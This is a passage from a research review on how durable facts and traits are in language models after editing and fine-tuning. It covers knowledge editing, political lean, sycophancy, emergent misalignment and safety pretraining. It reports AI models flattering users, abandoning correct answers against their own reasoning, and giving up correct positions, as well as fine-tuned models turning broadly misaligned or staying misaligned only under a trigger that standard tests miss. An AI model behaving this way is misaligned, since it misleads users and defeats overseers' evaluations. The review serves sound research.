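The tracing results were almost unrelated to editing success. At ROME's usual layer the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

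Hase and colleagues found similar results with MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and when the goal was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Across these variations, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that a change in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others, so editing a fact doesn't require finding where it is. The results also imply that developers can't use causal tracing to identify which facts will be hard to edit.

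The 94.7% doesn't show that the properties of a fact are unimportant. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from that one layer, which leaves very little for popularity or anything else to explain. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, a direct prompt is too easy a test to show much difference between facts. The tracing result does hold on harder tests, since tracing also predicted success poorly on paraphrased prompts.

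### Connected facts

Ma and colleagues held conversations with edited models and showed that related knowledge can bring back an old answer. In one case, they had edited a model to say that Richard Dawkins, rather than Stephen King, wrote *Misery*. The model gave the new answer at first, but it contradicted itself about who wrote the novel once the conversation turned to Dawkins's career as a biologist. Models went back to the old answer in 38% of conversations, and in another 22% they ended up rejecting the new answer without returning to the old one.

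A more systematic test supports the same conclusion. The researchers removed the old answer from a Wikipedia passage about the subject, then put the passage before the direct prompt. ROME's success rate fell from 99.9% to 55.7%, and the old answer came back in 26.3% of cases. With MEMIT, the success rate was 81.2%, and the old answer came back in 14.5% of cases.

Length alone is unlikely to be the cause. When Yan and colleagues added long unrelated passages, ROME still succeeded 89.8% of the time on a closely related model. They scored success differently, so 55.7% and 89.8% are only roughly comparable, but related text appears to reduce success much more than unrelated text.

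The kind of connection matters as well as the number. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) tested MEMIT edits after sentences containing words associated with the people and things in a fact. Without added context, the edits succeeded 90.9% of the time. In the condition with the largest difference, they succeeded 72.7% of the time after sentences with rare words and 88.0% after sentences with common ones. Rare words tend to be associated with fewer subjects, so they may cue the old fact more strongly. "Maine", for example, points to Stephen King more specifically than "writer" does.

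Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied connectedness more broadly in *KnowledgeSmith*. They used GPT-4o to organise knowledge about economics, physics, history and biology into networks with broad concepts at the top and specific cases at the bottom. They then tried to change knowledge at each level in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using up to 10,000 training samples per change.

The maximum change in the models' knowledge was smaller for higher or more central items. Edits to higher items also altered more of the related knowledge that should have stayed the same, whereas unlearning tended to spread too little. These findings agree with the entrenchment argument, but broad concepts are also common in training data. "Inflation" must appear in far more documents than any one central banker, so exposure frequency could produce the same limit.

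### Popular answers and accidental changes

Popular facts seem to be hard to change deliberately but easy to change by accident when a model is fine-tuned on other facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikidata. They used low-rank fine-tuning to teach false facts to three Qwen models and a Gemma model, then checked whether the models still answered other questions correctly. All four models were more likely to start getting a question wrong if its answer was popular.

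The two findings appear to conflict largely because they define "popular" differently. Ma and colleagues measure the popularity of a fact's subject, using page views and connections, while Zhang and colleagues count how many facts in their network share the same answer. The location of a small French village would be obscure by the first definition but popular by the second, because "France" is the answer to thousands of questions. The model may have read about the village only once or twice, or may be guessing from its French-sounding name. In either case, fine-tuning on something else could easily change its answer.

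Teaching a model a false fact about something popular also generally did more damage to other facts, though the pattern was clear in only one of the models. To rule out confusion between names, the researchers compared how similarly the names were spelled in about 139,000 pairs of facts. Spelling similarity barely correlated (0.05) with whether an answer became wrong. Very similar names did raise the risk, but they made up less than 1% of the pairs.

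The claim that errors travel along the connections between facts is less convincing, because the damage was so widespread that it looks more like a general disturbance. In one experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of the correct answers one link away became wrong, but so did 74.6% of those five links away. In another, the researchers taught the same model 100 false facts from CounterFact at once, and 89.9% of its correct answers about unrelated subjects became wrong.

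To remedy this, they added a retain loss on a small set of questions with popular answers. In the Qwen experiment, this reduced the average share of answers that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting a random selection of less popular answers instead reduced it to 74.7%, and protecting the rarest answers reduced it to 71.6%. The benefit didn't rise steadily with popularity, because protecting the rarest answers worked better than protecting the random selection.

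### Separating popularity, confidence and connectedness

Popularity, confidence and connections tend to occur together in ordinary text, as they did for the real facts in OLMo, so if an edit to the capital of France fails, any of the three could be the cause.

Each study isolates only some of the factors involved. Of these studies, only *LMEnt* separates the frequency of the old answer from that of the new one, but it doesn't count related facts and it makes its edits through the prompt. Ge and colleagues measured probability but not popularity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate a fact's connections from its frequency.

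Experiments with artificial data separate exposure frequency from connectedness most cleanly. The invented people in Krishnan and colleagues' data had few connections, so frequency can matter without connectedness. It is less clear whether connectedness matters when frequency is equal, because the equally frequent facts in Iofinova and Alistarh's experiment may not have depended on one another inside the model.

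A better test with real facts would need a model whose training data is public, such as OLMo. For each fact, a researcher could record the number of exposures, the confidence margin and the number of related facts the model has learned, then make the same kind of edit to every fact and test each edit on reworded prompts. If popularity no longer predicted success among facts with similar margins, confidence would be the better explanation. If edits to well-connected facts still failed more often among facts with similar margins and exposure counts, connections would have a separate effect.

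### Newer methods

More recent methods reduce the problem with rewording but don't eliminate it. Yan and colleagues add a small trained module that pulls the keys for different forms of a name closer together. In Llama-2-7B, this raised ROME's success rate with rephrased names that the module had not seen in training from 62.6% to 75.5%, and MEMIT's from 73.4% to 84.4%. The gains were much smaller when the name stayed the same but the rest of the prompt changed. ROME's success rate then rose only from 63.8% to 66.9%.

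Those figures are averages over all the facts tested, so they don't show whether the gap between popular and obscure facts shrank or grew. If the formula above is roughly right, bringing the keys closer together should help popular facts the most, because they need the highest similarity. But the average could rise even if only the obscure facts improved.

Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that a related gap persists. They found that central knowledge was still harder to change with AlphaEdit, a newer editor that had outperformed ROME and MEMIT in earlier tests. Zhang and colleagues' results show that connections also still matter for side effects in models from 2026, but they provide little evidence about whether a deliberate edit to a popular fact would hold.

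The choice of benchmarks makes it hard to see progress on this question. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) proposes a new editing method and tests it on GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B, using CounterFact and a set of facts about popular subjects. It uses the popular set to test whether edits hold when a prompt gives the subject another name or requires combining several facts, and CounterFact to test whether they hold when the prompt is paraphrased. Because these tasks differ so much, comparing their scores can't show the effect of popularity. Measuring that effect would require using the same prompts and the same kinds of fact for popular and obscure facts, as Ma and colleagues did. Repeating their comparison with a current editor on a current model would take fairly few resources.

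## Common behaviours in experiments and in deployed systems

Krishnan and colleagues could count how often OLMo's training data mentioned Paris near France, but traits such as flattery or a political lean can't be counted by searching for a string. Researchers who study behaviours therefore mostly measure prevalence in what models write, either by how often one model shows the behaviour or by how many models show it.

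Researchers have both measured and tried to change three behaviours: a left-of-centre political lean, flattery of users, and "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. The first two are common in commercial models. Researchers have mostly studied the third in models they deliberately made misaligned, so it provides evidence about traits that are broad within one model rather than traits that many models share.

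### Political lean

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, to 24 chat models from many developers, including an early version of Grok from Elon Musk's company xAI. Ten of the tests placed most of the models left of centre, while the Nolan Test classified most as centrist. *POW* (2025), a later paper on models' political views, puts the number of left-leaning models at 23 out of 24, which makes the trait close to universal across the models.

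The left lean was also fairly easy to change in the one model Rozado tried. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 31,848 snippets of right-leaning text, taken from magazines such as *National Review*, from books, and from answers to political questions that GPT-3.5 had written on request. The snippets came to 6.8 million tokens, and the model went through them twice. Olmo 3's pretraining used about 430,000 times as many tokens as this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model scored as right-leaning on the political tests. A second copy, trained on 34,434 left-leaning snippets, moved further left.

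This is an upper limit on the training required, because Rozado doesn't report trying less. The tests may also have been too easy, since the synthetic answers trained the model on much the same kind of question. In his follow-up, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado partly addressed this by asking models for policy recommendations instead of test answers, and the two fine-tuned models still mostly showed their intended leanings. He didn't train them further on something unrelated in either paper, so it isn't known whether the new leanings would have lasted.

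If models' common left lean resisted change, right-leaning data might have less effect than left-leaning data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) allows a rough comparison. It fine-tuned a model on left- or right-leaning economics content, then scored its answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

| Subject | Shift after right-leaning economics | Shift after left-leaning economics |
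|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | 0.32 to the right | 0.20 to the left |
| Environment | 0.24 to the right | 0.16 to the left |
| Education | 0.22 to the right | 0.18 to the left |
| Science and technology | 0.18 to the right | 0.21 to the left |

The right-leaning data had the larger effect on three of these subjects. This suggests that the models did not resist moving right, although a model that starts on the left also has more room to move that way. Models trained on left-leaning data also chose "left" over "right" more often than before when the words referred to literal directions rather than politics.

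The origin of the lean is less clear. Rozado's five base models (models with pretraining only) scored near the centre, which would suggest that the lean comes from post-training. But they gave invalid answers 42% of the time, and their scores were about what random guessing would produce. In his follow-up, base models' policy recommendations also leaned left, though more mildly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that Olmo 3's stances pointed the same way at every stage of training and differed only in strength. So post-training may amplify a lean that comes from pretraining, and developers need not have intended this. Rozado also suggests that developers could have spread the lean by accident when they trained new models on text from ChatGPT.

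More recent studies still find that models lean left. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites a survey of 43 models in which 76% favoured the Democrats in the 2024 US presidential race, and a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 political statements on which every frontier model scored left of centre.

### Grok in 2025

xAI is the developer that has most visibly tried to move its model the other way. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok while applying the system prompts (standing instructions that users don't normally see) that xAI had used at different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the prompts in use by 11 July 2025 had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social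 issues such as abortion, had moved left, in a passage of the *Times* article that FlowingData (2025) quotes.

Grok's individual answers could change very quickly. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Musk promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that the answer then became low fertility rates. But it was hard to limit changes to their intended effects. In early July, while instructed to be "politically incorrect", Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction, then restored an earlier prompt containing it on 15 July.

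xAI also had to correct a behaviour it apparently hadn't intended. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the fix in xAI's published prompts, where the company had added an instruction not to base responses on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

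Grok's leftward answers are a sign of the limits of prompts, though the *Times* took them as a sign of the limits on Musk's control. A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions, so much of the public version's slant was outside the weights. The *Times* tests don't show that fine-tuning would have failed to change the answers on abortion, and Rozado's experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests it might have succeeded.

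### Flattery of users

Flattery, which researchers call "sycophancy", includes praising users too much, endorsing bad decisions and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. It is also widespread. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues. They found that 11 models affirmed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did.

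The best-known attempt to correct sycophancy followed a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users much more than the previous version had. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

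That phrase suggests that OpenAI's training had to keep suppressing flattery, and that a modest change in the rewards was enough to let it grow. The company's written specification for its models discourages sycophancy, and the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the update clearly went against the company's stated approach.

OpenAI corrected the problem in two ways, neither of which involved further training. Late on the Sunday after the release, it changed the system prompt, which it says mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also promised to refine its training techniques. The case is a poor test of how easily flattery can be trained away, because restoring an old copy of the weights reverses any change made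 since that copy, whether the trait is common or rare. The rollback also left in place whatever flattery the older version already had.

Flattery is still common in 2026. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a stubborn, mistaken user who argued with another model for up to 25 turns. The simulated user read each reply and picked a new way to push back, such as an emotional appeal or a bad analogy. Half of the 200 conversations per model began with a question that assumed something false, and half with a request for advice that assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" if it asserted the false claim or the stereotype as a general truth.

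| Model | False claims, within 5 turns | False claims, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include cases (2% to 8%) in which the model never gave the correct answer in the first place. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all the conversations, including its own, though its judgments matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

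A correction can look durable only because the test is short. A developer who had trained GPT-5.6 Terra not to endorse stereotypes and tested it for five turns would have concluded that the training had worked completely, but after 25 turns the model had endorsed them in a fifth of conversations.

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that they detect metal electromagnetically, and maintained this until the twelfth turn, when it agreed with the user. In its written reasoning, it had called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues analysed collapses like this in models with readable reasoning, and found that the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of them, depending on the model. Written reasoning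 isn't a complete record of why a model answers as it does, but this is decent evidence that many of the failures don't come from a lack of knowledge, so teaching the model more facts about traffic lights wouldn't help much.

Post-training affects the rate, but the direction of the effect isn't obvious. Tang and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 that share a pretrained base. The version trained to reason at length endorsed stereotypes in 62% of conversations, compared with 44% for the ordinary chat version, while the two did about equally badly on false claims (88% and 90%). They didn't test GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether flattery has declined since 2025. Wu and colleagues say there are few comparable measurements of the newest models.

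Flattery also seems to be tied to other traits that developers want. Wu and colleagues describe experiments in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks where mistakes matter, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when users said they were sad. Scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall. A developer could therefore reduce flattery and then accidentally bring it back while adjusting the model's tone.

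### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports similar results from training on bad advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

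Wang and colleagues reversed this with very little training. They fine-tuned the model trained on insecure code on secure code instead, using 35 steps of four examples each. That makes 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. The share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps.

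The reversal was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on another subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while training on the original subject does more to undo its cause. They also warn that their results don't imply that light fine-tuning can fix every kind of misalignment.

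Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that remains after such corrections. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat, many more than Wang and colleagues had used. The model then looked almost entirely normal on the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answers like the code in its training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the prompt. GPT-4o gave none under that prompt before any fine-tuning. Whether this low rate of remaining misalignment amounts to suppression is a separate question from how quickly the visible behaviour goes away.

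Mixing good and bad data from the start left far more misalignment in place. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code and only 10% was ordinary chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the figure was 25.0% with the coding prompt. The good data did more to confine the misalignment to coding contexts than to remove it.

### Why the broad version is easier to learn

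Training examples that show only how to write insecure code or give bad medical advice can make a model generally misaligned. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared a generally misaligned model with one that misbehaved only on the training subject, and found the general version more stable and easier to learn. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a critique of how researchers measure the effect, the paper's central result is that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss, even though the training data was narrow.

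Wang and colleagues propose an explanation based on internal features that represent unpleasant characters. A model forms these features during pretraining, which includes a great deal of text by and about such characters. In GPT-4o, the researchers found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Strengthening an existing feature may be a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies only to medical questions. Reinforcement learning results are consistent with this explanation, because rewarding bad answers also produced broad misalignment even though the model received only a score for each answer.

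*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a similar case and describes attempts to block emergent misalignment during training. One earlier method penalised the internal features linked to misalignment, but the model became misaligned despite the penalty during a second pass through the data. Another failed because the model came to represent the same trait along different internal directions. The paper's own method removes the relevant directions, and the misalignment didn't return on a second pass.

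Turner and Soligo's result concerns which solution a model learns while training on harmful examples, so it doesn't show that the broad version is also harder to remove. A solution that fits harmful data well has no particular advantage once the data changes to good advice, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 140 good examples to reverse the trait. The failed penalties fit this reading too, because the harmful examples kept reinforcing the trait while the penalty worked against it. Preventing a trait under those conditions is a separate problem from reversing it once the data no longer favours it.

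### Does breadth predict durability?

A broad trait is one that a model shows across many kinds of prompt, so its behaviour rate is usually high on a varied test. The evidence on emergent misalignment suggests that breadth can make a trait easier to change. Training on good health advice corrected misbehaviour caused by training on code, presumably because both relied on something shared inside the model. The economics experiment shows the same for political views, since training on one subject changed the model's views on others.

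The imaginary model that signs its letters "Best regards" is a counterexample. Its habit was also broad, but it came back in kinds of letter that the corrections hadn't covered. The two cases differ in whether one internal cause produces all the instances. If it does, correcting some of them corrects the rest. If a model has learned the same habit separately in twenty settings, a developer may have to correct it in each one, and will probably miss a few.

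Real traits seem to fall between these extremes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on narrow harmful datasets and tested them on 822 varied prompts. Answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data, with distance measured inside the model before fine-tuning. The correlation averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similar prompts, which makes the correlation look stronger than it would for single prompts. Even "broad" misalignment therefore weakens with distance from the training data, and a correction would probably weaken with distance too.

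They also found that the internal cause of the harmful behaviour depends on the training data. The change inside a model trained on bad medical advice closely resembled the change from bad financial advice, but had almost nothing in common with the change from insecure code. When they removed the direction associated with insecure code from the medical model, its behaviour got worse. Two models can therefore give similarly harmful answers to the same questions but need different corrections, and the rate of harmful answers alone wouldn't reveal this.

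A broad trait is also easier for a developer to notice and collect examples of. Almost any set of test questions will catch a model that misbehaves everywhere, but one that misbehaves only in answers formatted as code can pass the usual tests, as Dubiński and colleagues' models did. A few examples might be enough to correct the remaining narrow misbehaviour once a developer has found it.

Emergent misalignment is a limited test of whether a trait's prevalence or origin predicts how easily it can be changed, because the broad trait was also new. Researchers introduced it into a finished model and removed it soon afterwards, whereas commercial models have probably had their political lean through several stages of training. A fair test would compare broad and narrow traits that one model learned at the same stage and that are equally strong on the prompts where each appears.

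### What case reports leave out

Flattery and the political lean have both persisted across several generations of models, which shows that their causes are still present but not that common traits resist change. Developers often make a new generation by pretraining again on similar text and then applying similar rewards, rather than by continuing to correct the old model's weights. A trait can therefore return each time even if it isn't hard to change.

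One of those causes is users' preference for flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering advice became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet they preferred and trusted the flattering models more. OpenAI launched its flattering update partly because the small group of users who tried it before release liked it, although some expert testers said it felt slightly off. A company that trains on users' ratings may be reinforcing flattery with one reward while trying to remove it with another. Reinforcement learning also works less well if the model almost never disagrees with users, because there are then few good examples to reward.

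In other cases, developers may not have tried very hard to change the trait. They have reason to work on flattery after a public embarrassment, but a mild political lean that most users don't notice might never become a priority. The surveys show that the lean persists, but they don't cover what each company did about it. Rozado reversed it in one model with a fairly small dataset, so lack of effort is at least as plausible an explanation as resistance to change.

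The published attempts are also unlikely to be representative. OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update after millions of people had used it. If its testers had caught the problem a week earlier, the company might have fixed it without writing about it. Companies also have little reason to publicise a failed correction unless users can see the failure. Outsiders could follow xAI's changes partly because the company publishes its prompts, which are much easier to inspect than a training run.

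This selection could make prevalence seem to matter even if it doesn't. Suppose a model has 100 common quirks and 100 rare ones, and 20 of each are hard to change. Users notice 80% of the common quirks but only 5% of the rare ones, and the company fixes every easy quirk that users notice. The public then knows of 16 common quirks that the company couldn't fix and one rare one. Common quirks would seem much harder to change, although a fifth of each kind is hard to change.

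Selection can also have the opposite effect and make traits look easier to change than they are. Researchers like to publish striking reversals, such as 140 examples undoing the effects of 6,000. If other forms of misalignment had needed 50,000 examples, fewer people might have heard about it. A developer could avoid both problems by listing a few dozen habits of one model in advance, measuring how often each appears, and giving each the same number of corrective examples. The list should include habits that users like and ones they dislike, and the developer would need to publish failures as well as successes.

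## Experiments on when in training a trait was acquired

Emergent misalignment took only about 140 examples to reverse, but the model had learned it in its most recent round of training. Traits acquired in pretraining may be harder to change. To test this, researchers have trained models on the same material at different stages and measured retention, or how much of the resulting trait survives later training aimed at something else.

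### Mixing the target data into pretraining

The cleanest of these experiments is in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models first on general web text, then on a smaller target collection, such as text about music, and finally on something unrelated, such as chemistry. For some models, they also mixed part or all of the target collection into the first stage.

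The main models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. Larger models had 1 billion parameters and were pretrained on about 20 billion. The music collection never exceeded 300 million tokens, so even a full copy of it made up only about 3% of the smaller models' pretraining data. Models this small score close to chance on many tests, so the researchers measured how well the models predicted unseen text of each kind.

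In the first experiment, each model trained on the music text until it stopped improving. By then, the models predicted music almost equally well, whether or not their pretraining had included any. After the chemistry stage, the more of the music collection a model's pretraining had included, the better it still predicted music.

The models with early exposure had also trained on the music text one extra time, which might explain the result. A second experiment ruled this out by giving every model one pass through the music text, split between pretraining and post-training in different proportions. Moving more of the text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better at it after the chemistry stage. Neither the total amount of music text nor the models' music performance before the chemistry stage can explain this reversal. Ji and colleagues'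 elasticity account doesn't explain it either, at least if only the size of a dataset matters, because the music dataset was the same size in every run.

It is less clear how much of the data a developer should move into pretraining. Feng and colleagues report that retention improved consistently as the share in pretraining rose, but also that the best share was between none and all. Both can be true only if retention stopped improving before the share reached 100%.

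To check whether the benefit depended on the training settings, they repeated the later stages with many learning rates. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserves more of an old skill but teaches less of a new one, so they compared the best trade-offs each kind of model could reach. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of data they tried at 135 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, it helped with music and with Tulu 3, a modern instruction dataset. With FLAN, an older instruction dataset, it made no noticeable difference to how much the model retained for a given amount of new learning.

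### What else changes when data moves earlier

Moving music text into pretraining changes when the model is trained on it, but also combines it with far more general text and changes the learning rate. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the learning rate peaked at 0.0005 in pretraining and at no more than 0.0002 in post-training.

A test of "replay", in which the developer mixes a little general text into post-training, gives some idea of how much training alongside general text matters. At 135 million parameters, 1% general text was enough to improve retention. At 1 billion, neither 1% nor 10% did much for the retention of music, although early exposure still helped. Mixing alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole benefit of early exposure in the larger models, but 10% is still far below the proportion of general text in pretraining.

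Dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of the network at each step, improved retention at both model sizes. When applied only during the music stage, it helped even in models that had not been trained on music before. So a trait learned late can be fairly durable if the developer changes the training method, and a prediction based only on the training stage would miss this.

The researchers also looked for a similar effect in OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They couldn't change its pretraining data, so they measured familiarity by how well the pretrained model predicted each of 50,000 instruction examples. They then trained the instruction-tuned version further on chemistry. Its predictions worsened about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones that it had predicted equally well before the chemistry training.

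This supports the idea that later learning lasts when it has a base in pretraining. But an example can also be familiar to a model because its wording is formulaic or because the same content appeared thousands of times in the training data. Familiarity therefore confounds training stage with exposure frequency, and the result may support the hypothesis about common traits as much as the one about early traits.

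### A two-layer explanation

To explain why early exposure helps, Feng and colleagues analyse a network with two layers of weights that does nothing except multiply and add. The network learns "features", which are directions in the input that it scales up or down, and each task requires a particular strength for each feature. There are three kinds (the examples from music are only illustrations):

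- Invariant features need the same strength in all three stages, as basic grammar might.
- Inconsistent features appear in every stage but need a different strength for the target task. The word "scale" could be one, since it usually means something else outside music.
- Specialised features appear only in the target data, as chord symbols might.

The mathematics is simple for a single feature. Let *a* and *b* be its weights in the two layers, so that its strength is *s* = *ab*. Let σ be the strength the task requires and *v* how strongly the training data use the feature. If the two weights are equal, gradient descent on the squared error changes the strength at the rate

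$$\frac{ds}{dt} = 2v\,s\,(\sigma - s)$$

in suitable units of time. Because of the factor *s*, a feature that starts near zero grows slowly, and one that starts at exactly zero never grows. With *v* and σ both equal to 1, a feature that starts at a tenth of full strength reaches half strength in 1.1 units of time. One that starts at a millionth takes 6.9 units. Gene variants under selection follow the same S-shaped curve.

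In the final stage, if the new training data never use a feature, the factor *v* is zero and the feature does not change.

The explanation is that a model pretrained only on web text has no features for chord symbols, so during the music stage it lowers its error by distorting features that other subjects also use. Chemistry text uses those features, so training on it moves them back. A model pretrained on a little music as well already has weak chord features, which the music stage strengthens and the chemistry stage does not change. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the model without early exposure to music forgets at least as much as the model with it.

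Wimsatt and Schank's argument about entrenchment also predicts that early traits last, but it attributes this to how much else depends on them. In the two-layer network, the early trait lasts because nothing else uses it.

The protection also depends on what the later training is about. The proof assumes that the final dataset never uses the specialised features. If a developer fine-tuned the model on wrong answers about chords, *v* would no longer be zero and the features would change like any others. The theory explains why a trait survives training on something else, but gives no reason to expect it to resist training aimed directly at it.

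Also, the weights in real networks start at small random values instead of zero, so a long enough music stage could build the missing features.

### Warning tags and harmless mathematics

Safety behaviour is a more practical test, because developers often release models that other people then fine-tune. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models to associate harmful text with a warning tag. They inserted the tag at random points in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length. They used the tags from pretraining onwards for one model, and only in the fine-tuning that taught it to follow instructions for another.

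Both models then trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety. Afterwards, the model that had seen the tags in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, and the other with about 30%.

The two models behind this large gap differed in more than the stage at which the tags appeared. The first model saw tagged text in both stages, so it saw much more of it. The paper describes the second model's pretraining as "standard", which may mean it lacked the other safety material too. This material included harmful web pages rewritten with explanations, dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and moral lessons. In a separate comparison using the same test, adding all three to pretraining reduced compliance from 38.8% to 20.0%. If the second model lacked them, the timing of the tags may account for much less of the gap.

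In the same project's main comparison, models with and without safety pretraining complied with almost no harmful requests after instruction tuning. They differed only after the mathematics training. As in the music result, the test a developer would naturally run before release didn't show which model would keep its behaviour.

The content of the training data mattered as well as its timing. Training only on the safest web text, with harmful passages removed and not replaced, raised compliance after the mathematics stage from 38.8% to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on text about harmful subjects hasn't learned how to respond to them.

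### Different starting points within pretraining

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kinds of safety material and the same size of model, but varied when the material first appeared. Pretraining lasted 600 billion tokens. The models trained on only safe text at first, and the safety material was added at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never.

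The researchers generated answers both by ordinary sampling from the ten most likely next tokens and with SafeBeam. SafeBeam tracks several possible continuations and repeatedly discards the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the warning tag.

| When tested | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
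| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics training | About 20% | 0% |

Under ordinary sampling, starting as early as possible was not the best choice at any stage. Sam and colleagues speculate that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, which gives safety training a more stable base. The advantage of an early start under SafeBeam is easier to explain, because SafeBeam depends on how well the model connects the tag with harmful text, and a model that has seen tags from the beginning has had the most practice. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text best in the models that had started earliest.

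The results differed again under deliberate attacks, in which the researchers searched for strings of text that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Under SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the one that started at 0%, but under ordinary sampling the starting point made no noticeable difference.

Models that started on safety material earlier were also trained on more of it. It was in the mix for all 600 billion tokens in the model that started at 0%, for 480 billion in the one that started at 20%, and for 240 billion in the one that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that more material didn't consistently produce safer models. That is a good reason to reject "more is better", but it doesn't isolate timing, because the same results could appear if safety peaked at an intermediate amount of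 material, regardless of when the model was trained on it. The experiment also doesn't test how long the effect of early material lasts once the material stops, because every schedule kept it in the mix until pretraining ended.

### The last data before post-training

Another experiment does hold the amount fixed. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had been trained on about 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics, or safety text containing harmful scenarios with critiques of unsafe answers. All six then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, which rewarded general helpfulness.

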